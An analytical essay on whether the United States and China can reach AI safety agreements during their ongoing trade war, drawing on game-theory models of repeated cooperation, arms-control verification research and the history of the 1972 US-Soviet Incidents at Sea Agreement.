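# Whether rival AI powers can negotiate safety agreements during continuous economic coercion

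## What counts as economic coercion, and what as a safety agreement?

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they have been in a trade war since 2018. Each taxes the other's goods and restricts the sale of things the other needs. The United States mainly restricts advanced computer chips, while China mainly restricts rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Both governments also accept that AI carries risks. A powerful system might help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or might escape its developers' control, and the damage could cross borders.

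When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments reached agreements on both trade and AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes among the results a trade package, an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026), the lead trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, set up the AI dialogue in the trade talks.

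Most of the restrictions stayed in place. The package lowers tariffs on about 30 billion dollars of imports in each direction, but only on what the White House called "non-sensitive goods" (AsiaOne, *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November amid new friction over American limits on AI chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Whether two states in this position can make lasting safety agreements depends a good deal on how one defines coercion and agreement.

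### Denial and bargaining

Economic coercion means using restrictions on trade, finance or technology to change a rival's conduct or to weaken the rival. A government that wants a change of conduct has to be willing to lift the restriction once it gets the change, since otherwise the rival has no reason to comply. If the government wants to weaken the rival, it has no such reason to lift the restriction. A *bargaining measure* is a restriction that a government intends to lift if the rival gives something in return. A *denial measure* is a restriction that keeps a capability from a rival and that the government does not intend to trade for a concession.

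China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 are a very clear example of a bargaining measure, because China could lift them as part of a deal without giving up anything it needed to keep. Export controls are rules that require a licence for selling listed goods or technology to certain buyers, or that forbid the sale. China had placed controls on some rare earths in April 2025. In October it widened them greatly and added certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The next month, after Trump and Xi had met in South Korea, it paused the new measures for a year, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the end of the mineral controls among China's commitments, and the United States cut one of its tariffs.

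The American controls on advanced AI chips are different because Washington maintains them to limit China's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. If it dropped them in return for large Chinese purchases of soybeans, American farmers would gain, but China would have the chips, and the purchases would not restore the compute gap that the controls were meant to preserve.

Governments do not sort their measures under these headings, and legal form is no guide, since both examples here are export controls. Better evidence is what a government has accepted in exchange for easing a measure. One US rule extends export controls from firms on a restricted list to their affiliates. It looks like a denial measure because it stops a listed firm from buying through a subsidiary, but Washington suspended it during the truce and prolonged the suspension in November 2026, as Ma (2026),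 in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In practice, Washington has treated the rule as something to trade. It seems to treat semiconductor controls differently. Chinese analysts told Li (2026), in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, that the negotiations had not yet touched the chip controls.

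Neither government applies the word "coercion" to itself. Trump justified his 2025 tariffs by declaring America's trade deficits a national emergency, and the White House presented that November's deal as one that "safeguards U.S. economic strength and national security". China's tariff commission calls its own tariffs "countermeasures" in Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report (Wu, 2026), gives that label some support in the case of the rare-earth controls, which it also describes as a response to American tariffs. But a tariff that answers a tariff is still pressure on a rival to change its conduct, so the definition does not depend on who started. The Chinese experts in Ma's article urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.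 On the same day, the tariff commission in Beijing said it would adjust its own tariffs depending on what Washington did next.

### Tariffs and rare earths since April 2025

The current round began in the spring of 2025, when Trump used the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act to put tariffs on goods from most of the world. China responded with tariffs and, in April, the first rare-earth controls. In May the two sides lowered their tariffs for 90 days, and in August they extended the reductions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* puts the resulting average tariffs at 49 per cent on Chinese goods and 31 per cent on American goods.

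After China widened its mineral controls in October, negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur and drew up the arrangement now called the truce. The United States agreed to keep an additional 24 per cent tariff suspended for a year, and China adjusted its countermeasures to match. The average American tariff rate fell to 39 per cent. The arrangement was to run until 10 November 2026.

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court took away the American side's main instrument, ruling six to three that the president could not use the emergency law to impose tariffs. *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal* (Popli, 2026) describes the decision as a blow to the centre of Trump's economic programme. Trump then turned to two sections of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 allowed him to impose a 10 per cent tariff on all countries, but only for 150 days, which ran out on 24 July. Section 301 permits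 tariffs on countries that the government finds are using unreasonable or discriminatory trade practices. *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026) calls it the more durable option. The average American rate fell to 34 per cent after the ruling, but with a new 12.5 per cent tariff under Section 301 it was back at about 36.5 per cent by the end of July. The Chinese average was 31 per cent, the same as a year earlier.

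Beijing condemned the July tariffs but did not immediately retaliate (Xu, 2026, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*). It also rejected an American charge that Chinese companies had used distillation, training their AI models on the outputs of American ones. So the tariff dispute already included AI two months before the leaders announced a dialogue on AI risks.

In September the two sides extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Each government issued orders in early November to put the extension into effect. The details below come from Ma, the Congressional Research Service and AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

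| Government | Measure | Position until 10 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Additional 24 per cent tariff on American goods | Suspended |
| China | Additional 10 per cent tariff on American goods | In force |
| China | October 2025 export controls on critical minerals and related technology | Suspended |
| China | Trade restrictions on 27 named American firms | Suspended |
| China | Special port fees on ships with American links | Suspended |
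| United States | Measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries | Suspended |
| United States | Export controls on affiliates of listed firms | Suspended |
| United States | Section 301 tariff of 12.5 per cent on Chinese goods | In force |

The 24 per cent tariff that Washington promised to suspend rested on the emergency law, so since the ruling it has had nothing to suspend. China is still suspending its own 24 per cent tariff. That probably explains why the tariff commission, when it announced the extension, pointed to American plans to replace the lost tariffs with Section 301 ones.

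Coercion between the two countries is *continuous* in the sense that its level rises and falls, with some quiet months, but the restrictions do not end. A government suspends a measure for two months, 90 days or a year and leaves the order on the books. The measure returns when the period runs out unless officials act, so they have to decide repeatedly to keep it from resuming. New measures also arrive while earlier ones are suspended. At the end of November, little more than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, Washington proposed new Section 301 duties on 14 economies, including China, with increases of 15 to 20 per cent, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions* records an investigation, open since October 2025, into whether China kept to an earlier trade deal, which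 could lead to further measures.

Suspending trade controls also does not always restore earlier conditions. The White House described the November 2025 deal as effectively eliminating China's mineral controls. Ten months later, Wu notes, the White House was still working with Beijing to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels".

Economic coercion can be continuous even as the truce becomes more stable. The truce has so far outlasted a Supreme Court ruling, a new set of tariffs and a dispute over chips, and some Chinese academics see it as the start of something steadier. Wang Yong of Peking University told Li that the talks had moved beyond a "stop-the-bleeding truce", though he also called the results partial. A safety arrangement between these governments would still have to start and operate while some restrictions were in force and others could return, and the first date that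 might cause it trouble is already scheduled.

### From a contact line to inspections

Safety agreements vary as much in weight as restrictions do in purpose. For AI, it is useful to distinguish six kinds, from the lightest to the heaviest.

1. **A contact line.** Each government names officials whom the other can reach at any hour. Neither owes the other any particular message.
2. **Incident notice.** Each side undertakes to tell the other when a certain kind of event happens, such as the theft of a dangerous model or an AI-run cyberattack that is spreading. This takes an agreed description of the event, and preferably a deadline. The line that carries such notices is an *incident channel*.
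3. **Exchange of methods.** The two sides explain to each other how they test models for dangerous abilities. They need not hand over the models, or even the results.
4. **Shared standards.** Both governments require the same tests or safeguards of their own companies. Each enforces the rule at home and takes the other's word for the rest.
5. **Limits on development.** Both agree not to build or release certain systems, or not to put more than a set amount of compute into training one. Here a state gives up a capability that it could have had.
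6. **Inspected limits.** The same promises, with people or instruments to check them, for instance inside data centres.

Bessent's plans as of early November 2026 belong at the light end. He said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Diplomats call modest steps like these *confidence-building measures*, which lower the risk that one side misreads the other. Advance notice of a military exercise is the classic example.

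Each kind of agreement asks a state to reveal or give up roughly more than the one before it, though a government might well find it harder to admit that someone had stolen a model than to explain a test. A state's *exposure cost* is what it loses when the information it shares for safety also helps its rival to compete or coerce. Inspection can make this cost high. If Chinese officials let American inspectors count the chips in a data centre, they would also be showing the government that runs the chip controls which chips had got through.

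"Agreement" here covers all six kinds, whether or not the parties sign a treaty. A narrower definition would exclude everything Washington and Beijing have announced on AI so far, as well as informal arrangements that may hold up better than a treaty. But under the wide definition, a plain "yes, rivals can agree" would tell the reader almost nothing, because even bitter enemies can usually exchange telephone numbers. A useful answer also has to say how substantial an agreement they can reach.

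### Carve-out and issue linkage

Two further terms describe how an agreement relates to the wider conflict between its parties. A *carve-out* keeps cooperation on one danger separate from that conflict. The standard example is the 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow to prevent collisions between their warships, which both sides could keep while remaining enemies. *Issue linkage* makes a deal on one subject depend on conduct or concessions on another. The November 2025 bargain linked several issues. China promised to halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl and also made promises on rare earths and American chip firms, while the American commitments included the tariff cut.

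Linkage can help or hurt a safety agreement. A government that cares little about a danger may still cooperate in exchange for lower tariffs, but it may stop when the tariffs go back up. A carve-out gives up the chance to gain cooperation through tariff cuts in order to avoid losing it when tariffs rise.

The AI dialogue of 2026 does not fit neatly under either term. It is a separate item in the list of summit results, with no condition tying it to tariffs or minerals, and in that respect it looks like a carve-out. But trade negotiators created it during a round of trade talks, and the same two men, He and Bessent, lead both. If the truce lapsed in January and the trade talks stopped, they would have to decide whether to keep meeting about AI.

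## Why would states that are harming each other still cooperate against a danger?

Two governments can be enemies and still both lose from the same event. If their warships collide by accident, sailors may die on both sides and neither government gets anything it wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling and the defence specialist Morton Halperin built a theory of arms control on this overlap in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They did not ask the superpowers to trust each other or settle their quarrel. They thought a government could plan its own defences while looking for steps it could take with its enemy that would benefit both. In *The Future of Arms Control*, from the same year, Schelling argued that war and preparation for war are not zero-sum, since one side's loss is not always the other's gain. Enemies can therefore bargain over making war less likely, less destructive, or less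 costly to prepare for. Schelling added that such bargains might not even reduce the number of weapons.

A common interest does not guarantee cooperation, though. Each side may want the danger reduced but prefer that the other do the work. Suppose two states promise to warn each other when someone steals a dangerous AI model. A state that receives warnings but hides thefts of its own models does better, for the moment, than one that reports honestly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had kept their promise.

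Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that repeated dealings give each side a reason to cooperate, because one that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. He and Robert Keohane then applied the idea to relations between states, which have no higher authority to enforce their promises. The argument holds only if the states value future payoffs. Charles Lipson notes in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984) that if two sides meet only once, future payoffs are worth nothing and cheating is always the best choice.

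### One game, worked through

In this model, two states deal with each other once a year. Each year, a state either cooperates (keeps its safety promise) or cheats. The payoffs are on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| State cheats | T = 4 | P = 1 |

Each state also weights payoffs in the next round by a factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. A government that expects to lose office soon might have a much lower δ.

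Now suppose that both states cooperate until one of them cheats, after which neither ever cooperates again. Game theorists call this a grim trigger, and Game Theory 101's *Issue Linkage*, a teaching page, presents it as a way for states to keep cooperation going by threat alone. A state that always cooperates gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ)

A state that cheats now gets 4 once and 1 in every later round:

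4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1−δ)

Suppose a state receives 3 in each round of mutual cooperation, 4 in the round when it cheats, and 1 in every later round because cooperation has collapsed. If it values each round at δ times the one before, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4(1−δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. In general the threshold is (T−R)/(T−P), where T is the payoff from cheating, R the payoff from cooperating, and P the payoff after cooperation collapses. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 in total and cheating 13. When δ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 4.25, so the deal fails.

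### Steady coercion

If economic coercion lowers each state's payoff by 2 in every round, whatever either does about the danger, the payoffs become T = 2, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −2. The threshold is (2−1)/(2+1), which is still 1/3.

So mutual harm does not by itself remove the reason to cooperate. A state cannot escape the tariffs by cheating on the safety deal, and it does not invite them by keeping it, so they drop out of the comparison. A denial measure comes close to this case, since good conduct on safety would not lift it. (A restriction on AI chips may not drop out so neatly, because it can also change what a state gains from cheating on an AI agreement.)

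This result holds only if neither state has a better alternative to the whole relationship. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that also choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arming to deter the other side makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for the arms, and the states can cooperate only as far as what he calls a "war constraint" allows. Coercion could have a similar effect. Suppose it reduces the value of cooperation by 2 a round, to 1. A state that could get 1.5 a round by breaking off relations entirely would have stayed before the coercion began, but would now leave.

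### What the rival learns

Exposure undermines cooperation much more than steady tariffs do. Suppose keeping the safety promise means handing over information, which lowers the state's payoff by 1 in each round. R falls to 2 and S to −1, while T and P stay the same because a state that cheats hands over nothing. The threshold doubles to (4−2)/(4−1) = 2/3. If exposure lowers the payoff by e, the threshold is (1+e)/3, and once e reaches 2, no amount of patience will support the deal.

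Sharing information may harm one state more than the other, and the deal lasts only if each finds it worthwhile. The state with more to hide therefore limits how much the two can share. If one state runs export controls and the other is trying to get round them, the second will usually have more to hide.

Sharing information also raises an old objection to the whole approach. The game assumes that each state looks only at its own payoff. Realists, who see international relations mainly as a competition for power, deny this. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the classic statement of their objection, argues that Axelrod, Keohane and their allies dealt with the fear that a partner will cheat but overlooked the fear that an honest partner will gain more and use the gain later. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) concedes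 that liberals cannot dismiss this worry with so simple a game.

The game can include his objection if each state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction k of the rival's. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3−3k, successful cheating still 4 (the victim gets 0, so there is nothing to subtract), and mutual cheating 1−k. The threshold for δ becomes (1+3k)/(3+k). A state that minds the rival's gains half as much as it values its own needs a δ of about 0.71 instead of 0.33. If it minds them equally, the threshold is 1 and cooperation can't be sustained.

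Grieco's critics agreed that such a concern would matter. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepted that it obstructs cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters far less when there are more than two competitors or when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. The first exception offers little reassurance about AI, because two countries do so much of the leading work. The second is more useful, because governments would gain almost nothing by cheating on some safety measures. For example, a government that refuses to answer an emergency line during a crisis mostly hurts itself.

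Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states need not have any taste for being ahead to care about a rival's gains. They care when the rival could turn those gains against them, which in his model depends on how much a state would lose by using force. This seems the most useful version of the argument for studying economic coercion, because it makes k depend on the subject under negotiation. In a trade dispute, Washington could make little use of a Chinese warning that a cyberattack was spreading, but it could make good use of inspectors' chip counts.

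### Penalties and linked deals

Coercion can also support a deal if a state holds some of it in reserve. Suppose the two states would impose extra restrictions only after cheating, which would lower P from 1 to 0. The threshold then drops from 1/3 to (4−3)/(4−0) = 1/4. The drop is larger when cooperation is harder. With an exposure cost of 1, the same penalty lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

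A penalty deters cheating only if a state can avoid it by acting honestly. A government that already imposes every trade restriction it can bear has none left to add if its rival cheats, so its coercion gives the rival no reason to comply.

A penalty of this sort is a form of issue linkage, since it makes trade depend on safety conduct. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most linkages in the news at the time looked like attempts by strong countries to extend their power from one issue to another. They used the economics of exchange to add a mutually beneficial reason for linkage. Two states may each care more about a different issue, so they can trade concessions.

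If an agreement on incident notice is worth 4 to one state and −1 to the other, the second state will refuse it. If the first state adds a tariff cut worth −1 to itself and 2 to the second, the package is worth 3 to the first and 1 to the second, and both can sign. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, called the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal the zone of possible agreement, and found that adding an issue can create or widen it. Adding an issue can also shrink or destroy the zone. If neither government can give way on the added issue, the safety deal that both wanted fails too, and removing that issue restores the zone.

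Linkage works over time as well as within a single package. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed that two players in several repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once can sustain cooperation in a game where cooperation would not be rational if that game were played by itself. For example, a trade deal with the original payoffs needs a δ of at least 1/3, and a safety deal with an exposure cost of 1 needs at least 2/3. If cheating on either ends both, a state that cheats will cheat on both at once, so the payoffs add up to T = 8, R = 5 and P = 2. The joint threshold is then (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 1/2.

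- At a δ of 0.6, the safety deal would fail alone and survives when the states link it to trade.
- At a δ of 0.4, the trade deal would survive alone, and linking the two destroys both.

Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2003) examines the same trade-off among larger groups of states. Linking an economic issue to a public good, a benefit from which nobody can be excluded, may lead more states to help provide the good but fewer to cooperate on the economic issue.

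Threats may move a rival less easily than the numbers indicate. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that governments are most willing to sanction adversaries but get the smallest concessions from them. Adversaries expect further disputes, so each fears that conceding now will weaken its position, or its reputation for firmness, in the next one. Drezner was writing about pressure to extract a concession. A rival may be less resistant to a penalty that both sides accepted when they made the deal, because it involves no new demand, but a government that changed course because of the penalty would still look as if it had backed down.

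### When the quarrel ends the deal

Linking AI safety to trade is a problem for China and the United States because their trade relations break down for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose that in each round an outside quarrel has a chance q of ending the safety deal for good. A state deciding whether to keep its promise must then discount the future for both its own impatience and the chance that the deal will not survive to the next round. The condition for keeping the promise becomes δ(1−q) ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

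| Case | T, R, P | Threshold | Highest q that passes when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4, 3, 1 | 1/3 | 63% |
| Steady coercion of 2 | 2, 1, −1 | 1/3 | 63% |
| Exposure cost of 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 2/3 | 26% |
| Extra penalty after collapse | 4, 3, 0 | 1/4 | 72% |
| Exposure cost and extra penalty | 4, 2, 0 | 1/2 | 44% |

The rows with a penalty assume that it falls however the deal ends, which seems realistic enough in a trade war.

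These percentages are the highest levels of risk at which a state still has reason to honour the deal while it exists. A deal can meet that condition and still end quickly. With q at 26 per cent, a quarrel ends it after about four rounds on average, and with q at 63 per cent, after fewer than two. For a deal to last, q must be far below the figures in the table.

A carve-out is meant to lower q, while linkage usually raises it. For the deal with the exposure cost, a carve-out that holds q to 20 per cent makes δ(1−q) 0.72, so the deal passes its threshold of 2/3 without any penalty. Linking the deal to trade lowers the threshold to 1/2, but if linkage also raises q to 50 per cent, δ(1−q) is only 0.45 and the deal fails. Linkage helps when the wider relationship is more stable than the safety deal and hurts when it is less stable, as is more or less the case with the tariff truce.

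### Seeing enough without seeing too much

So far each state has known at once when the other cheated. If cheating can stay hidden, the cheater collects 4 in every round until the victim notices and responds. If the chance of that in each round is d, cooperation requires δ(1+2d) ≥ 1, which is the earlier condition δ ≥ 1/3 when d is 1. A patient state needs little monitoring. At a δ of 0.9, a d of 6 per cent is enough. But the required d rises with the exposure cost, to 22 per cent when the cost is 1 and 56 per cent when it is 1.5. Above 1.7, even certain detection and response cannot sustain cooperation.

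The value of d also depends on whether a state responds to cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is so attached to its agreements that it keeps honouring them long after opponents have stopped. If that is right, a rival can expect a low d however good American intelligence is. The institute also mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they think critical. In the game, this objection means that T is too high for any realistic threat to outweigh.

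The usual way to raise d is to let the other side look, and looking reveals other things. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, made this the centre of a formal model. One state may arm in secret, and the other may respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. A deal between them has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** The chance of catching a violation must be high enough to deter it.
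- **Security.** What the monitoring state learns must not give it so large an advantage that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal.

If a state can meet the transparency requirement with its own spies and satellites, the two can make a deal without inspections. If it cannot, they need a level of openness that meets both requirements, and sometimes no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a workable deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. So when a deal fails, distrust of the inspected state cannot be the only cause. The inspected state must also fear that the inspector might use what it sees.

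Their historical evidence fits the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit aircraft and armies. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because the sites they wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that guarded him, and Washington was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. In the late 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators eased the trade-off by dropping a demand for inspection anywhere at any time. They settled on access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

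The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. The cases were also chosen for variety rather than at random. They do establish, through governments' own private papers, that governments of very different kinds worried about the problem.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to produce, or hard to tell from civilian goods, and they rate cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from a related problem, which is that states want to restrain a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. AI has most of these properties. An outside monitor that reports only whether each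 side is complying could in principle remove the trade-off, provided that both governments trust it to keep everything else secret.

### What the game leaves out

The game treats each state as a single player with fixed payoffs, but real governments have courts, elections and factions. For example, the Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's tariffs was not part of either government's strategy. Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) extends the repeated game to domestic politics, so that a broken bargain at home can set off a breakdown abroad, and the reverse. Domestic politics can also help cooperation. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or from unrest can open the way to arms control. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge by signing lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deceit take a calculated risk on an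 agreement with intensive inspection.

Misperception is a more serious gap. Under a grim trigger, one false accusation ends cooperation forever, so the chance of a false alarm undermines cooperation in the same way as q. That chance may be high for AI, because a government could easily blame its rival for an attack by criminals. States can protect themselves by forgiving a first offence, but this weakens the deterrent against committing one.

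The threat of lost cooperation also works only if there is a later round. If one breach could cause a catastrophe, the victim's response would come too late to matter. But the risk of catastrophe can also discourage cheating when the cheat would suffer too. A state that skips safeguards on a dangerous system runs the risk itself, so its true T may be lower than it looks.

A race with a prize for arriving first makes cooperation harder. At a δ of 0.9, the original deal fails once T, the payoff from cheating, rises above 21, and a state that expected decisive power from building some system first might put T far higher. It might also expect that nobody could punish it afterwards, so the later rounds would not deter it at all. A government that saw AI this way would still have reason to keep a contact line open, since that would not slow it down in the race, but it would have very little reason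 to honour a limit on training.

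## Why did rules on incidents at sea serve Washington and Moscow better than Washington and Beijing?

On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made low passes beside the American aircraft carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard the bomber. The year before, the US destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan while trying to keep them away from another carrier's aircraft. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of such encounters, in which crews deliberately bumped each other's ships and staged mock attacks.

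The danger had grown with the Soviet fleet. In the early 1960s Moscow mostly followed American ships with unarmed spy vessels that looked like fishing trawlers, so a collision was unlikely to turn into a battle. Later in the decade it sent warships. According to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, by the naval historian David Winkler, Soviet officials apparently feared that one of their own inexperienced officers would start a showdown between the superpowers.

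Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. John Warner, who became Secretary of the Navy just before the talks ended, led the American side. Naval staffs negotiated in two nine-day sessions and kept the talks away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. President Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972 gave them a deadline. Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement there.

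### What captains and pilots had to do

Under the agreement, a captain or pilot operating near the other side's forces has to:

- keep well clear and follow the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions;
- stay out of the way of formations, and of ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling;
- use agreed signals to show what he is about to do;
- never simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and never shine a searchlight onto the other ship's bridge.

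Each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to a short summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 1974 the navies added a signal code, in which "UY2" means that a ship is preparing a missile exercise and "ZL3" means that the crew received a signal but could not understand it (FAS, *Incidents at Sea*, 2009).

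One clause requires a ship that is watching another to keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance" (quoted in Raynova 2016, *Main elements of the relevant agreements*). So the two governments accepted that surveillance would go on and made it safer.

At the first yearly review, in May 1973, Washington and Moscow added a protocol that forbids mock attacks on merchant ships. The protocol places no obligations on those ships, which mattered little between the superpowers but would have mattered a good deal off China.

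The negotiators also left out limits on the number of ships or weapons, and the agreement does not apply in territorial waters or to submerged submarines. Smith attributes the lack of rules for encounters between submerged submarines to American insistence. The Soviet side wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two forces, but the Americans refused because it would have restricted where their ships and aircraft could go. Either rule would have required one navy to give up something it valued, such as the secrecy of its submarines.

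### How a complaint travels

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American officers, sets out what happens after a bad encounter. The captain reports it at once, and Navy headquarters can then raise it with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. Within 15 working days, the captain's command sends a full report with a chronology, a chart of both ships' movements and preferably video. If the Russians accuse an American ship, that ship must report too. Officers from the two navies then argue over the reports at the yearly review. Headquarters may not call its talks with the attaché diplomatic protests, which Washington makes through diplomats.

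This procedure largely avoids the trade-off between checking and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. A crew knows immediately when someone aims a gun at its ship, and the other navy learns little from the complaint that its own crew did not see. The U.S. Navy warns its officers that close-up pictures taken for intelligence make poor evidence, and asks for wide shots with part of their own ship in the foreground. In the terms of the repeated game, the chance of detection is close to 1 and the loss from exposing secrets is close to zero.

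The people involved also mattered. Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, who led the Americans at the first review, ordered his delegation to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets", as Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie*. The Soviet delegation's luggage had gone missing on the way, and when Admiral Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of his visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

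### How far did the incidents fall?

Incidents are usually said to have fallen from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, a figure Pedrozo takes from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged the agreement favourably in a 1985 article, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. The same year John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's first Navy Secretary, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he gave no number.

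Bogart, in *Incidents at Sea*, another review of Winkler's history, notes that the book lists some 250 hostile encounters from 1945 to 1972, and over 300 since then with Russia and China together. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it. If there really were 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s, the list omits most of them, so it cannot confirm or refute the fall to 40.

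There are further reasons to be cautious about the decline in recorded incidents. American officers decided which incidents to count, and the agreement gave them a new reason to record them. McKinney points out that Winkler spoke or wrote to almost every important American participant but used virtually no Russian sources, so his work doesn't show whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault. US-Soviet relations were also improving in 1972 for other reasons, so some of the decline might have happened without the agreement.

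The best evidence that the agreement served Washington and Moscow well is probably from October 1973, when the two countries sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean to back opposite sides in the Arab-Israeli war. Pedrozo notes that no serious incident occurred between them and gives the agreement part of the credit.

### Seventeen years of sanctions

Washington put economic pressure on Moscow throughout this period.

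| Restriction | Purpose | The sea agreement meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Western controls on strategic technology, from 1949 | Denial of military technology | Began and continued under the controls |
| Jackson-Vanik amendment, from January 1975 | Freer emigration, especially for Soviet Jews | The navies went on meeting |
| Grain embargo, January 1980 to April 1981 | Punishment for the invasion of Afghanistan | Review in Moscow, May 1980 |
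| Gas pipeline sanctions, December 1981 to November 1982 | Pressure over martial law in Poland | Review in Moscow, 1982 |

The clearest comparison is with the trade agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in October 1972, five months after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Moscow cancelled it in response to the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which withheld normal tariffs and government credit from communist countries that restricted emigration. Nobody had linked the naval agreement to emigration, and it remained in effect.

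After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States came close to linking the naval agreement to that dispute too. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that Pentagon officials considered postponing the 1980 review or moving it to neutral Vienna. Then, in April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the *Harlan County*, an American ship that was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the head of the Navy considered a delay as well. M.J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, persuaded them to go ahead. He argued that if the Americans postponed, Moscow could claim that they had broken the agreement and demand a new one, and that the review was the place to complain about the *Harlan County*. Two weeks later the American delegation raised the complaint in Moscow.

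The Americans showed their displeasure at the invasion by refusing the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts, rather hurt, kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews stayed austere under Reagan. Earlier Soviet delegations had toured New York and Newport, but the 1981 visitors saw the Smithsonian museums and a home-and-garden shop in Virginia. Still, Lehman said in 1983 that the talks had worked very well. He said the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them, and the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

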